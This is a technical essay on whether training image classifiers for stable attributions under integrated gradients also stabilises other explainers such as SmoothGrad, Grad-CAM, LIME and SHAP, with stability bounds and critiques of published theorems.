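# Does training a network for stable explanations under one attribution method stabilise the others?

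## The explainers, the training, and what transfer means

An attribution method, or explainer, scores each input feature for its part in a model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the scores form a heat map over the image. People use these maps to check what a model relies on, for instance whether a pathology model that reports a malignant tumour is responding to the tissue a doctor would examine. However, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that a change too small to see can shift the heat map to a different part of the image without changing the predicted class. Other researchers then began to train networks whose explanations stay stable under such changes, which required choosing an explainer to train on.

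*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) trains networks for stable explanations under integrated gradients, which adds up the model's derivatives along a line from a blank image to the real one. In one example, a photograph of a windflower, an attack on an ordinarily trained network left only 0.1% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels still among the top 1,000. For two networks trained for stability, the figures were 58.8% and 60.1%. All three networks still predicted "windflower". Suppose an analyst then explains a stable network's predictions with SHAP, which hides parts of the picture and records how the output changes. The training loss contained no SHAP term, so integrated gradients is the trained explainer and SHAP is a held-out one. Whether the SHAP explanations are also steadier is an open question.

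### What each explainer reads

Whether stability transfers from one explainer to another depends largely on which parts of the model each one uses. Here $f(x)$ is the score the model gives its predicted class on an input $x$. Each explainer uses only values, derivatives or internal quantities at particular points, so irregularities in $f$ elsewhere don't affect it.

The input gradient is the simplest:

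$$\mathrm{Grad}(x)=\nabla f(x)$$

The gradient gives each pixel the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) and called it a saliency map. It depends on $f$ only near $x$, which makes it quick to compute but unstable between similar images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image along a segment so short that the images at its two ends look identical to a person. The network classified every image along the segment correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied by a large fraction of the gradient's largest entry.

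Their remedy was to average the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\eta_j),\qquad \eta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

In the original SmoothGrad experiments, about 50 noisy copies of an image sufficed, and noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range looked best. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, noise of 0.1 moves a typical copy about 39 units in Euclidean distance, while an attack that shifts every value by 8/255, a common limit, moves the image only about 12. So SmoothGrad mostly samples the function outside the region where attacks take place. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) also prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that the SmoothGrad map of $f$ is exactly the input gradient of a blurred version of $f$. Some of the map's stability therefore comes from the explainer,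 however the network was trained.

Integrated gradients answers a different complaint, that a gradient can vanish where a feature matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the variable produced the entire output. They choose a baseline $x'$, for images usually a black picture, and integrate along the straight line from it to the input:

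$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. With a black baseline, the line runs through dimmed copies of the photograph, most of them far from the original.

Grad-CAM takes its readings inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that record where learned patterns occur in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map by the average derivative of the class score with respect to its $Z$ cells, add the maps, and keep the positive part:

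$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

For the older VGG and AlexNet networks, the result is a 14 by 14 grid. In networks that average each feature map and pass the averages straight to a linear classifier, the weights $\alpha_k$ equal the classifier's weights up to a constant factor. They do not vary with the input, so a Grad-CAM map can change only if the feature maps change.

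Attention maps apply to transformers, where each layer computes a matrix $W_\ell$ of weights for mixing information between positions in the input. Weights from a single high layer are a poor guide to the input, because by then every position already holds a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the matrices through the layers, with an identity matrix $I$ to represent the connections that carry each position forward unchanged:

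$$R=A_LA_{L-1}\cdots A_1,\qquad A_\ell=\tfrac12W_\ell+\tfrac12I$$

In a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, attention rollout scores at the top layer had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word. The correlation for raw attention was 0.29. In a sentiment classifier, where the scores were compared with input gradients instead, the correlation for rollout was only 0.13.

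Rollout is, by construction, only loosely tied to the prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout, unlike Grad-CAM, gives the same map whichever class scores highest. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve. Rollout's average over attention heads includes even a head whose output the later layers don't use.

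LIME and SHAP use no derivatives. They are removal-based explainers: they hide some features and record the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who introduced LIME, divide an image into patches, grey out random sets of them, and fit a linear model $g$ to the network's outputs on the results:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_g\sum_{z'}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

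Here $z'$ marks each shown patch with a one and each hidden patch with a zero, $z$ is the resulting picture, and $\Omega$ limits how many patches may receive a score. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. The copies range from nearly intact to nearly all grey, and the weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ falls as the distance $D$ between $z$ and the original $x$ grows.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the score of feature $i$ as

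$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In practice one fills the unknown features with values from other data, or with averages. The factorials give subsets of every size the same total weight, $1/d$, so a nearly blank picture counts as much as a nearly complete one. Lundberg and Lee also prove that LIME's regression returns exactly these values under one particular choice of weights. What separates the two explainers is largely how heavily they count copies far from the original.

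| Explainer | What it takes from the model | Where it takes it | Fixed by the function $f$ alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Derivatives | The input itself | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Averaged derivatives | A noisy cloud around the input | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Averaged derivatives | The line from a baseline to the input | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and derivatives with respect to them | The last convolutional layer | No |
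| Attention maps | Attention weights | The attention layers | No |
| LIME | Outputs | Part-hidden copies, the near ones weighted most | Yes |
| SHAP | Outputs | Part-hidden copies, every degree of hiding weighted equally | Yes |

The last column matters because two networks can compute the same function in different ways internally. Sundararajan and colleagues require an explainer to give both networks the same scores. Explainers that use internal quantities may not do so, and so even a perfectly smooth $f$ does not alone determine how a Grad-CAM or attention map behaves.

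An example from the same paper shows how much the choice of points can matter. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, $(1,0)$. The Shapley calculation uses the corners $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$, where $f$ is zero. Since neither variable raises $f$ on its own, each gets $\tfrac12$.

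### Attacks on explanations, and how to measure the damage

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. To test it, researchers search for the worst small change. For an explainer $E$ and a measure of difference $D$, Ghorbani and colleagues state the attribution attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(E(x),E(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\; \mathrm{class}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{class}(x)$$

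The first constraint lets no single feature change by more than $\varepsilon$, and the second preserves the prediction. The problem depends on the explainer $E$, so the solution $\delta$ for integrated gradients generally differs from the one for SHAP. Other explainers are also vulnerable to such attacks. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) shows bird photographs on which similar attacks redirect the maps of GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and GradSHAP, a gradient-based approximation to SHAP.

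A successful attack shows that the explanation is unstable at that input, but a failed attack does not show that it is stable, because the search may have been poor. The search is harder for an explainer that needs hundreds of model evaluations per map.

The size of the damage depends on $D$, and the usual measures can disagree badly. Suppose five features have these scores before and after an attack:

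| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that the two maps have in common. For $k=2$, the top features in both maps are 1 and 2, so the intersection is 100%. For $k=3$, the third feature is 3 in the first map and 5 in the second, so the intersection drops to two thirds.

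Rank correlation compares the complete orderings. The ranks go from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, so the differences are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2, and their squares sum to 10. Spearman's formula then gives $1-\frac{6\cdot10}{5(25-1)}=0.5$. Kendall's version counts pairs of features. Six of the ten pairs keep their order and four reverse it, so the score is $(6-4)/10=0.2$.

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the maps. The products of matching scores sum to 0.265, and the squared scores in each map sum to 0.285, so the distance is $1-0.265/0.285\approx0.07$, which is close to no change.

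Depending on the measure, the same attack left the explanation unchanged, slightly rotated or thoroughly reshuffled. Rank correlations give unimportant features as much influence as important ones, and the great majority of pixels in a photograph are unimportant. Comparing explainers requires even more care. When a Grad-CAM map of 196 cells is enlarged to the size of the photograph, neighbouring pixels change together in blocks, so its top-1,000 intersection is not comparable to that of a pixel-level map. The safest comparison keeps the explainer and measure fixed and changes only the network.

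Cosine distance and the rank measures also ignore the overall size of the scores. This is useful because a network can make the absolute change in its gradient small merely by having small gradients. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise each map before comparing it, because an attack that scales every score equally has not changed which features matter.

### Stability training and two senses of transfer

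Stability training adds a penalty to the normal classification loss $\ell$. The penalty grows with the largest change that a nearby input $\tilde x$ can cause in the trained explainer $T$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(T(x),T(\tilde x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Published losses vary this template, and some penalise a substitute for the change.

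Stability transfers when training a network for stable explanations under one explainer also makes a held-out explainer more stable. Measuring transfer requires two networks of the same design, one trained normally and one with the penalty, and a direct attack on each, which is optimised against the held-out explainer itself. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 500 small photographs, with separate attacks on each of several gradient-based explainers. They left out removal-based explainers, such as SHAP, because earlier attacks had not focused on them, so their results do not apply to the analyst who uses SHAP.

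"Transfer" has another meaning in the same literature. In a transferred attack, one finds an input change by attacking one explainer and then applies a different explainer to the changed input. Wang and colleagues also tested this. They attacked the input gradient on 200 ImageNet photographs and found that the same changes disturbed integrated gradients more than SmoothGrad. They conclude that models with smoother geometry run less risk from transferred attacks. But the experiment used a single network with standard training, and the smoothing was in the explainer, so it is little evidence of what stability training does to a network.

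A transferred attack and a direct attack can easily give opposite results. If images built to upset integrated gradients barely change SHAP's explanations, the network might be stable under SHAP, or the attack might have transferred poorly. Poor transfer is likely enough, since each copy of the image that SHAP uses has some patches hidden, which removes the attacker's changes to those patches. Only a direct attack on SHAP can distinguish these cases. A transferred attack that succeeds proves that the held-out explainer is unstable at that input. Such attacks are also a realistic threat, because attacking the input gradient takes far less compute than attacking SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

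### A smoother function, or masking

There are two ways to interpret successful stability training. Wang and colleagues favour a geometric interpretation, in which the penalty makes the learned function smoother. The input gradient changes more slowly as the input moves (the function has lower curvature), so $f$ is closer to linear around each image. Every explainer that depends on $f$ in that region should then become more stable, whether or not the loss includes it.

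The other possible explanation is masking, in which training makes one explainer look stable while the function stays as irregular as before at the points other explainers evaluate. This can happen even with a simple function. Suppose we add a spike of height 1, less than 0.1 wide, at $(0,3)$ to the earlier example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ doesn't pass near the spike, so integrated gradients still gives $(1,0)$. SHAP does evaluate the function at $(0,3)$, so its scores change from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to $(0,1)$. If the input then moves from $(1,3)$ to $(1,3.1)$, the output stays at 1, and the input gradient and integrated gradients both stay at $(1,0)$. But SHAP now evaluates the function at $(0,3.1)$, which is off the spike, so its scores return to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. A penalty on changes in integrated gradients would be zero for this move.

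The readings make different predictions about held-out explainers. If training smooths the function near each image, the input gradient should gain stability most reliably. SmoothGrad uses noisy copies further from the image, and LIME and SHAP use part-hidden copies that are further still, so these methods should gain only if the smoothness extends to those copies. A smoother $f$ may or may not stabilise Grad-CAM and attention maps. Under pure masking, only the trained explainer should gain.

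Training can make a network's function smoother near the image and still mask the instability that an analyst finds in SHAP. This happens if the function becomes smoother within the small region that the penalty covers but stays as rough as before among half-grey pictures. It is therefore only weak evidence that training smoothed nothing if SHAP explanations don't become more stable. Directly attacking explainers that depend on the same neighbourhood as the one used in training, or measuring the curvature there, gives better evidence.

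## What is proved for explainers built from input gradients

The input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are all built from $\nabla f$. If $\nabla f$ changes slowly from point to point, all three explanations change slowly too, and a short calculation shows how slowly. This is the main theoretical reason to expect stability to transfer, but it requires $f$ to be smooth wherever the explainer evaluates it, which training may not achieve.

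### Three bounds from one condition

Suppose the gradient has Lipschitz constant $K$ on some region, so that any two points $u$ and $v$ in it satisfy

$$\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|\le K\|u-v\|$$

If $f$ has continuous second derivatives and the region is convex, the smallest such $K$ is the largest curvature in the region, meaning the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives $H$. The gradient changes by $\int_0^1 H(x+td)\,d\,dt$ along the straight line from $x$ to $x+d$, and $H$ can stretch $d$ by at most its largest absolute eigenvalue.

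The bound for the input gradient is the condition itself, with $u=x+d$ and $v=x$:

$$\|\mathrm{Grad}(x+d)-\mathrm{Grad}(x)\|\le K\|d\|$$

For SmoothGrad, add the same noise $\eta$ to both images. Each noisy pair is still exactly $d$ apart, so

$$\|\mathrm{SG}(x+d)-\mathrm{SG}(x)\|\le\mathbb E\,\|\nabla f(x+d+\eta)-\nabla f(x+\eta)\|\le K\|d\|$$

The same holds for an average over 50 copies, provided both maps use the same 50 draws, because fresh draws change the map even if the image stays the same. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so strictly $K$ has to hold everywhere. If a noisy pair leaves the smooth region with small probability $p$, and the gradient's norm never exceeds $G$, a weaker bound of $K\|d\|+2pG$ holds.

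Integrated gradients takes one more step. Write $b$ for the baseline and $A(x)=\int_0^1\nabla f(b+\alpha(x-b))\,d\alpha$ for the path-averaged gradient, so that $\mathrm{IG}(x)=(x-b)\odot A(x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Adding and subtracting $(x-b)\odot A(x+d)$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(x+d)-\mathrm{IG}(x)=(x-b)\odot\big(A(x+d)-A(x)\big)+d\odot A(x+d)$$

At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the two paths are only $\alpha\|d\|$ apart, so their gradients differ by at most $K\alpha\|d\|$. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is one half, which means $\|A(x+d)-A(x)\|\le\tfrac K2\|d\|$ and

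$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x+d)-\mathrm{IG}(x)\|\le\tfrac K2\,\max_i|x_i-b_i|\,\|d\|+\max_i|A_i(x+d)|\,\|d\|$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a black baseline, $\max_i|x_i-b_i|$ is at most 1. The part of the bound without $K$ remains even if $f$ is linear. For $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the input gradient is constant, but integrated gradients equals $(x-b)\odot w$ and changes by $d\odot w$. This change is mild because a slightly brighter pixel gets a slightly larger score. Wang and colleagues prove no bound for integrated gradients, as a NeurIPS reviewer of their paper pointed out, but the same smoothness condition implies one.

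| Explainer | Largest change in the map | Where $\nabla f$ must be $K$-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | $K\lVert d\rVert$ | The line from $x$ to $x+d$ |
| SmoothGrad | $K\lVert d\rVert$ | A noise cloud around that line, with a typical radius of $\sigma\sqrt N$ for $N$ features |
| Integrated gradients | $\big(\tfrac K2\max_i\lvert x_i-b_i\rvert+\max_i\lvert A_i(x+d)\rvert\big)\lVert d\rVert$ | The triangle with corners $b$, $x$ and $x+d$ |

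A small $K$ close to the photograph guarantees only that the input gradient is stable. For the one-feature function $f(x)=|x|$, the input gradient is 1 at every point between $x=0.30$ and $x=0.25$. SmoothGrad with noise 0.2 falls from 0.87 to 0.79 between those points, because more of the noisy copies land below zero, where the gradient is $-1$. Integrated gradients has the same weakness, because it averages gradients over dimmed copies of the photograph on a path from black. If a penalty covers only input gradients within 8/255 of each training photograph, these bounds do not constrain $f$ on the copies near black. A penalty on integrated gradients does involve those copies, but it constrains the average gradient along the path, not the gradient at each point.

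### From the size of a change to its direction

These bounds limit how far a map moves, but an analyst cares which features matter most, and that depends on the map's direction. If a map has length $m$ and moves by at most $c<m$, the angle $\theta$ between the old and new maps satisfies $\sin\theta\le c/m$. For the input gradient, $c/m$ is $K\|d\|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. If this ratio is one half, the cosine distance is at most $1-\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.13$. Multiplying $f$ by 0.1 leaves the ratio unchanged.

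Feature rankings are harder to protect. A change of size $c$ in the explanation cannot swap two features whose scores differ by more than $\sqrt2\,c$, but most pixels in a photograph have scores much closer together than that. Low curvature can therefore keep the top features in place while the rank correlation over the whole image falls sharply. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains networks to keep the ranking itself stable and compares this approach with others, including Hessian penalties.

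*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) studies the direction of the gradient. Its attack changes a photograph imperceptibly so that the heat map matches any picture the attacker chooses, such as one displaying the words "this explanation was manipulated". The network's outputs hardly change, so the original and altered images lie on nearly the same surface of equal output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if the gradient's direction changes greatly within a tiny distance, the surface must bend sharply there.

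Their theorem makes this precise. Let $u(p)=\nabla f(p)/\|\nabla f(p)\|$ be the direction of the gradient at a point $p$, and let $q$ be a nearby point on the same surface. Then

$$\|u(p)-u(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,q)\le\beta C\,d_g(p,q)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest bending of the surface near $p$ (its largest principal curvature), $d_g$ is the shortest distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient's length is at least some $c>0$ on that part of the surface, and that the network uses softplus activations. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and $\beta$ sets how tight the rounding is.

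The layers' weights bound the Hessian's norm by $\beta\tilde C$ for a constant $\tilde C$. The surface's principal curvatures come from the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface and divided by the gradient's length. That length is at least $c$, so no curvature exceeds $\beta\tilde C/c$. Adding up how much the gradient turns along the shortest path on the surface gives the result. For example, the function $f(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ in two dimensions has circles as its surfaces of equal output. Its Hessian is the identity and its gradient at radius $r$ has length $r$, so the curvature is $1/r$. Moving a distance $s$ around the circle therefore turns the gradient by $s/r$ radians.

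Two almost identical images may be far apart along the surface if they sit on opposite sides of a fold, and their explanations can then be completely different without contradicting the theorem. Real attacks also change the output slightly and so leave the surface. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) drops the surface and bounds the change in the raw gradient by the largest Hessian norm times the length of any path between the images. On a straight line this is the $K\|d\|$ bound, except that it uses the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue.

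They also bound the Hessian of a fully connected network by its weights. With softplus activations, $L$ layers and a weight matrix of norm $w$ in every layer, their bound comes to

$$\|H\|_F\le\frac\beta4\sum_{m=1}^{L}w^{L+m}$$

For ten layers and $\beta=10$, this gives 25 when $w=1$ and about 5.2 million when $w=2$. A limit that grows so fast is useless as a guarantee for a particular network, but Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues use it to justify smoother activations and weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. They also penalise the Hessian directly during training.

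Both theorems become weaker as the activations approach ReLU, because $\beta$ then goes to infinity. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant inside each piece and jumps at the boundaries, and no finite $K$ holds on a region that contains a jump. For example, $\min(x_1,x_2) = x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is a small ReLU network. Moving its input from $(1,1.01)$ to $(1.01,1)$ leaves the output at 1 but flips both the input gradient and integrated gradients (from a baseline of zero) from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. For ordinary image classifiers, the three bounds therefore describe what would happen if training made these jumps small enough or moved them far enough away.

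### A small gradient need not be a stable one

Wang and colleagues start from a different property, the Lipschitz constant $L$ of $f$ itself, which limits the length of the gradient. Their Theorem 1 states that if $f$ has constant $L$ on a ball around $x$, the input gradient is stable there with a constant of order $L$. The proof picks the point $x^*$ in the ball where the ratio of change in gradient to distance is largest. Neither gradient is longer than $L$, so they differ by at most $2L$, and the ratio is at most

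$$\frac{2L}{\|x-x^*\|}$$

The paper concludes that the ratio is proportional to $L$, but the denominator shrinks as $x^*$ approaches $x$, so the bound grows without limit. The argument shows only that two vectors of length at most $L$ differ by at most $2L$, so the gradient could still reverse completely over an arbitrarily short distance.

A function with one feature shows that this can happen:

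$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x),\qquad f'(x)=1+10\cos(1000x)$$

The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ is a straight line with ripples a hundredth of a unit high. Its gradient never exceeds 11 in magnitude, so its Lipschitz constant $L$ is 11. But between $x=0$ and $x=\pi/1000\approx0.00314$, the gradient falls from 11 to −9, a change of about 6,400 per unit of distance. Ripples ten times finer and ten times shallower would leave $L$ at 11 and make this rate ten times larger, so no fixed multiple of $L$ can bound it.

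Training methods that shorten the gradient in the hope of steadier explanations do not necessarily stabilise its direction. Dividing the function above by ten makes the absolute change in the gradient smaller, but the gradient still changes sign, from 1.1 to −0.9, so the cosine distance is 2, the largest possible value.

Theorem 3 in the same paper uses the correct quantity, curvature. It gives $\delta\max_i|\xi_i|$ as a bound on how much the input gradient changes within a distance $\delta$ of $x$, where $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. But the proof uses a first-order approximation of that change and evaluates the Hessian only at $x$. The rippled line has second derivative $-10{,}000\sin(1000x)$, which is zero at $x=0$, so the formula gives a change of zero there even though the gradient reverses a short distance away. A true bound needs the largest curvature within $\delta$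 of $x$, so low curvature measured only at the photograph is weak evidence of a smooth function.

The penalty that Wang and colleagues build on this theorem involves further substitutions. They penalise the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, not of the class score, and they use a formula for ReLU networks that treats the network as linear around each image:

$$\tilde H=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

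where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores and $p$ contains the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p_1(1-p_1)\|w_1-w_2\|^2$, where $p_1$ is the probability of the first class and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two columns of $W$. The jumps between linear pieces do not appear in it. It also shrinks as the network grows more confident: for the same gradients, it is about 25 times smaller at $p_1=0.99$ than at $p_1=0.5$. Theorem 3 therefore can't show that training on this penalty smooths the class score, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

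Curvature is still the usual theoretical measure of stability for these explainers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) also uses the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian and links it to the learning rate.

### Why transfer need not run both ways

If the gradient is $K$-Lipschitz everywhere, all three explainers are stable. The converse is false, as the rippled line shows. With a single feature and a baseline of −1, completeness makes integrated gradients equal to $f(x)-f(-1)$, which is about 1.008 at $x=0$ and 1.011 at $x=0.00314$. This attribution changes by 0.00314, the same amount as the input, while the input gradient changes from 11 to −9.

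SmoothGrad averages the ripples away. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=1+10\cos(1000x)\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$$

For $\sigma=0.01$ the exponential is $e^{-50}$, so the exact SmoothGrad score is almost exactly 1 at both points. But an estimate from 50 noisy copies has a standard error of about 1, as large as the score itself, and reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 copies.

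Similarly, any ripple of height $a$ and frequency $\omega$ changes the output, and so the total of the integrated gradients scores, by about $a$. It changes the input gradient by $a\omega$ and the curvature by $a\omega^2$. In the example, these changes are 0.01, 10 and 10,000. Because averaging suppresses the fine irregularities that differentiation amplifies, an explainer that averages can be stable on a function that is still very rough. A network trained for stable integrated gradients could in principle keep all its fine ripples, and an analyst who switched to the input gradient would then see them. Training on the input gradient gives a stronger theoretical guarantee, but only over the region the penalty covers.

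This proves that the loss on integrated gradients allows such ripples, so the input gradient is an informative held-out explainer for networks trained with that loss. It does not prove that real networks trained this way keep the ripples.

### Stability that comes from the smoothing

SmoothGrad has the opposite problem as a held-out explainer, because it is stable to some degree on any network with bounded output. Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues gives the rate. If $|f|$ never exceeds $F$, the SmoothGrad map has Lipschitz constant at most

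$$\frac{2F}{\sigma^2}$$

The proof does not require $f$ to be smooth. SmoothGrad equals the input gradient of the blurred $f$, so its stability depends on the blurred function's curvature. In any direction, this curvature equals $\frac1{\sigma^4}\mathbb E[(s^2-\sigma^2)f(x+\eta)]$, where $s$ is the component of the noise $\eta$ in that direction. Since $s^2$ has mean $\sigma^2$ and $|f|\le F$, each of the two terms in the expectation contributes at most $F\sigma^2$ in magnitude. Dividing their sum by $\sigma^4$ bounds the curvature by $2F/\sigma^2$.

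The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee for images. If $F=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the constant is 200. A similar calculation shows that no SmoothGrad map is then longer than about 8, so two maps can differ by at most 16. The bound reaches 16 when the image has moved 0.08 units, far less than the distance of about 12 in a typical 8/255 attack. The paper also proves that for large enough $\sigma$ this upper bound is lower than the corresponding one for the input gradient. But comparing upper bounds doesn't establish which explainer is more stable, and in the example with $|x|$ the input gradient was more stable.

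Even so, smoothing can have a large effect in practice. On $\min(x_1,x_2)$, where the other two explainers flipped from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, SmoothGrad with noise 0.1 only moves from about $(0.53,0.47)$ to $(0.47,0.53)$. Dombrowski and colleagues got a similar effect in image classifiers, without retraining them, by computing the explanation from a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. As they lowered the softplus parameter $\beta$, the manipulated heat maps returned to the originals. They prove that, for a network with one layer, replacing ReLU with softplus in this way is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular noise distribution. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations were also less effective than attacks on the unsmoothed ones.

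In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) tried to turn this effect into a guarantee for any network. They average an explainer's maps over a ball of radius $r$ around the image. An attack that moves the image also moves the ball, but the region shared by the old and new balls contributes equally to both averages, so only the regions they don't share can change the result. If no individual map is longer than $M$, the averaged map moves by at most $MV_U/V_S$, where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls.

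That step is sound, but its guarantee is weak in high dimensions, where two balls barely overlap even when one is only slightly shifted from the other. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, a ball of radius 3.5 and an attack of size 0.5, the overlap is under 5% of a ball's volume. The averaged map may then move by $1.9M$, close to the maximum possible $2M$.

Wang and Kong also derive a lower bound on the cosine between the two averaged maps, but their printed formula can put it too high. For the input gradient of $f(x)=1-|x|$ with $r=0.5$, moving the input from −0.45 to 0.45 changes the averaged gradient from 0.9 to −0.9. The cosine is therefore −1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45. The formula gives the cosine for a change in the map at right angles to the original map, and a change that partly opposes the original can turn the map further. Wang and Kong found no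 violations in tests on 200,000 attacked digit images per setting. This suggests the formula held for those networks and attacks, but the minimum cosines they report, between 0.30 and 0.64 on digits, are not guaranteed.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims for a guarantee on each pixel of an attribution map instead of on the whole map. It treats the map as a segmentation, in which every pixel has a label, and applies existing noise-based guarantees for segmentation. Here too the guarantee comes from adding noise to the network's input, and the network need not have been trained for stability.

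Stable SmoothGrad maps on a stability-trained network are therefore not evidence of transfer unless an ordinarily trained network, with the same noise and number of copies, gives less stable ones. Wang and Kong provide the numbers for such a comparison. They attacked smoothed and unsmoothed explanations directly on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One network had ordinary training and another used IG-NORM, the integrated-gradients penalty of Chen and colleagues. The scores are Kendall rank correlations between the maps before and after the attack:

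| Explainer | Ordinary training | IG-NORM training |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Input gradient | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Smoothed input gradient | 0.17 | 0.42 |

The score is 0.28 higher for smoothed integrated gradients on the trained network than for plain integrated gradients on the ordinary one. Smoothing alone accounts for 0.21 of that gain, and training adds only 0.07. Smoothing the input gradient, which gives a method close to SmoothGrad, did almost nothing on the ordinary network, but training raised the smoothed version's score by 0.25. Smoothing also made the IG-NORM network's rankings slightly less stable. The bounds allow this because they limit how far a map moves, not how many low-scoring pixels change rank.

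## What is proved for LIME and SHAP

The curvature bounds for gradient-based explainers don't apply to LIME and SHAP, which use only the model's outputs. Their stability depends on how fast the output changes rather than how fast the gradient changes. It is easier for a network to have a slowly changing output than a slowly changing gradient, but the output must change slowly on partly hidden images, and stability training mostly uses whole ones.

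### The bound for SHAP

Suppose SHAP fills hidden features with fixed baseline values, so that $v(S)$ is the output of $f$ on a copy of $x$ that shows only the features in $S$. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $f$ around these masked copies. If the input moves from $x$ to $x+d$, each copy changes only in its visible features, so it moves by at most $\|d\|$ and $v(S)$ changes by at most $L\|d\|$.

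A SHAP score is a weighted average of differences $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. At worst the two terms move in opposite directions, so each difference changes by at most $2L\|d\|$. The weights add up to one, so the average obeys the same limit:

$$|\phi_i(x+d)-\phi_i(x)|\le 2L\|d\|$$

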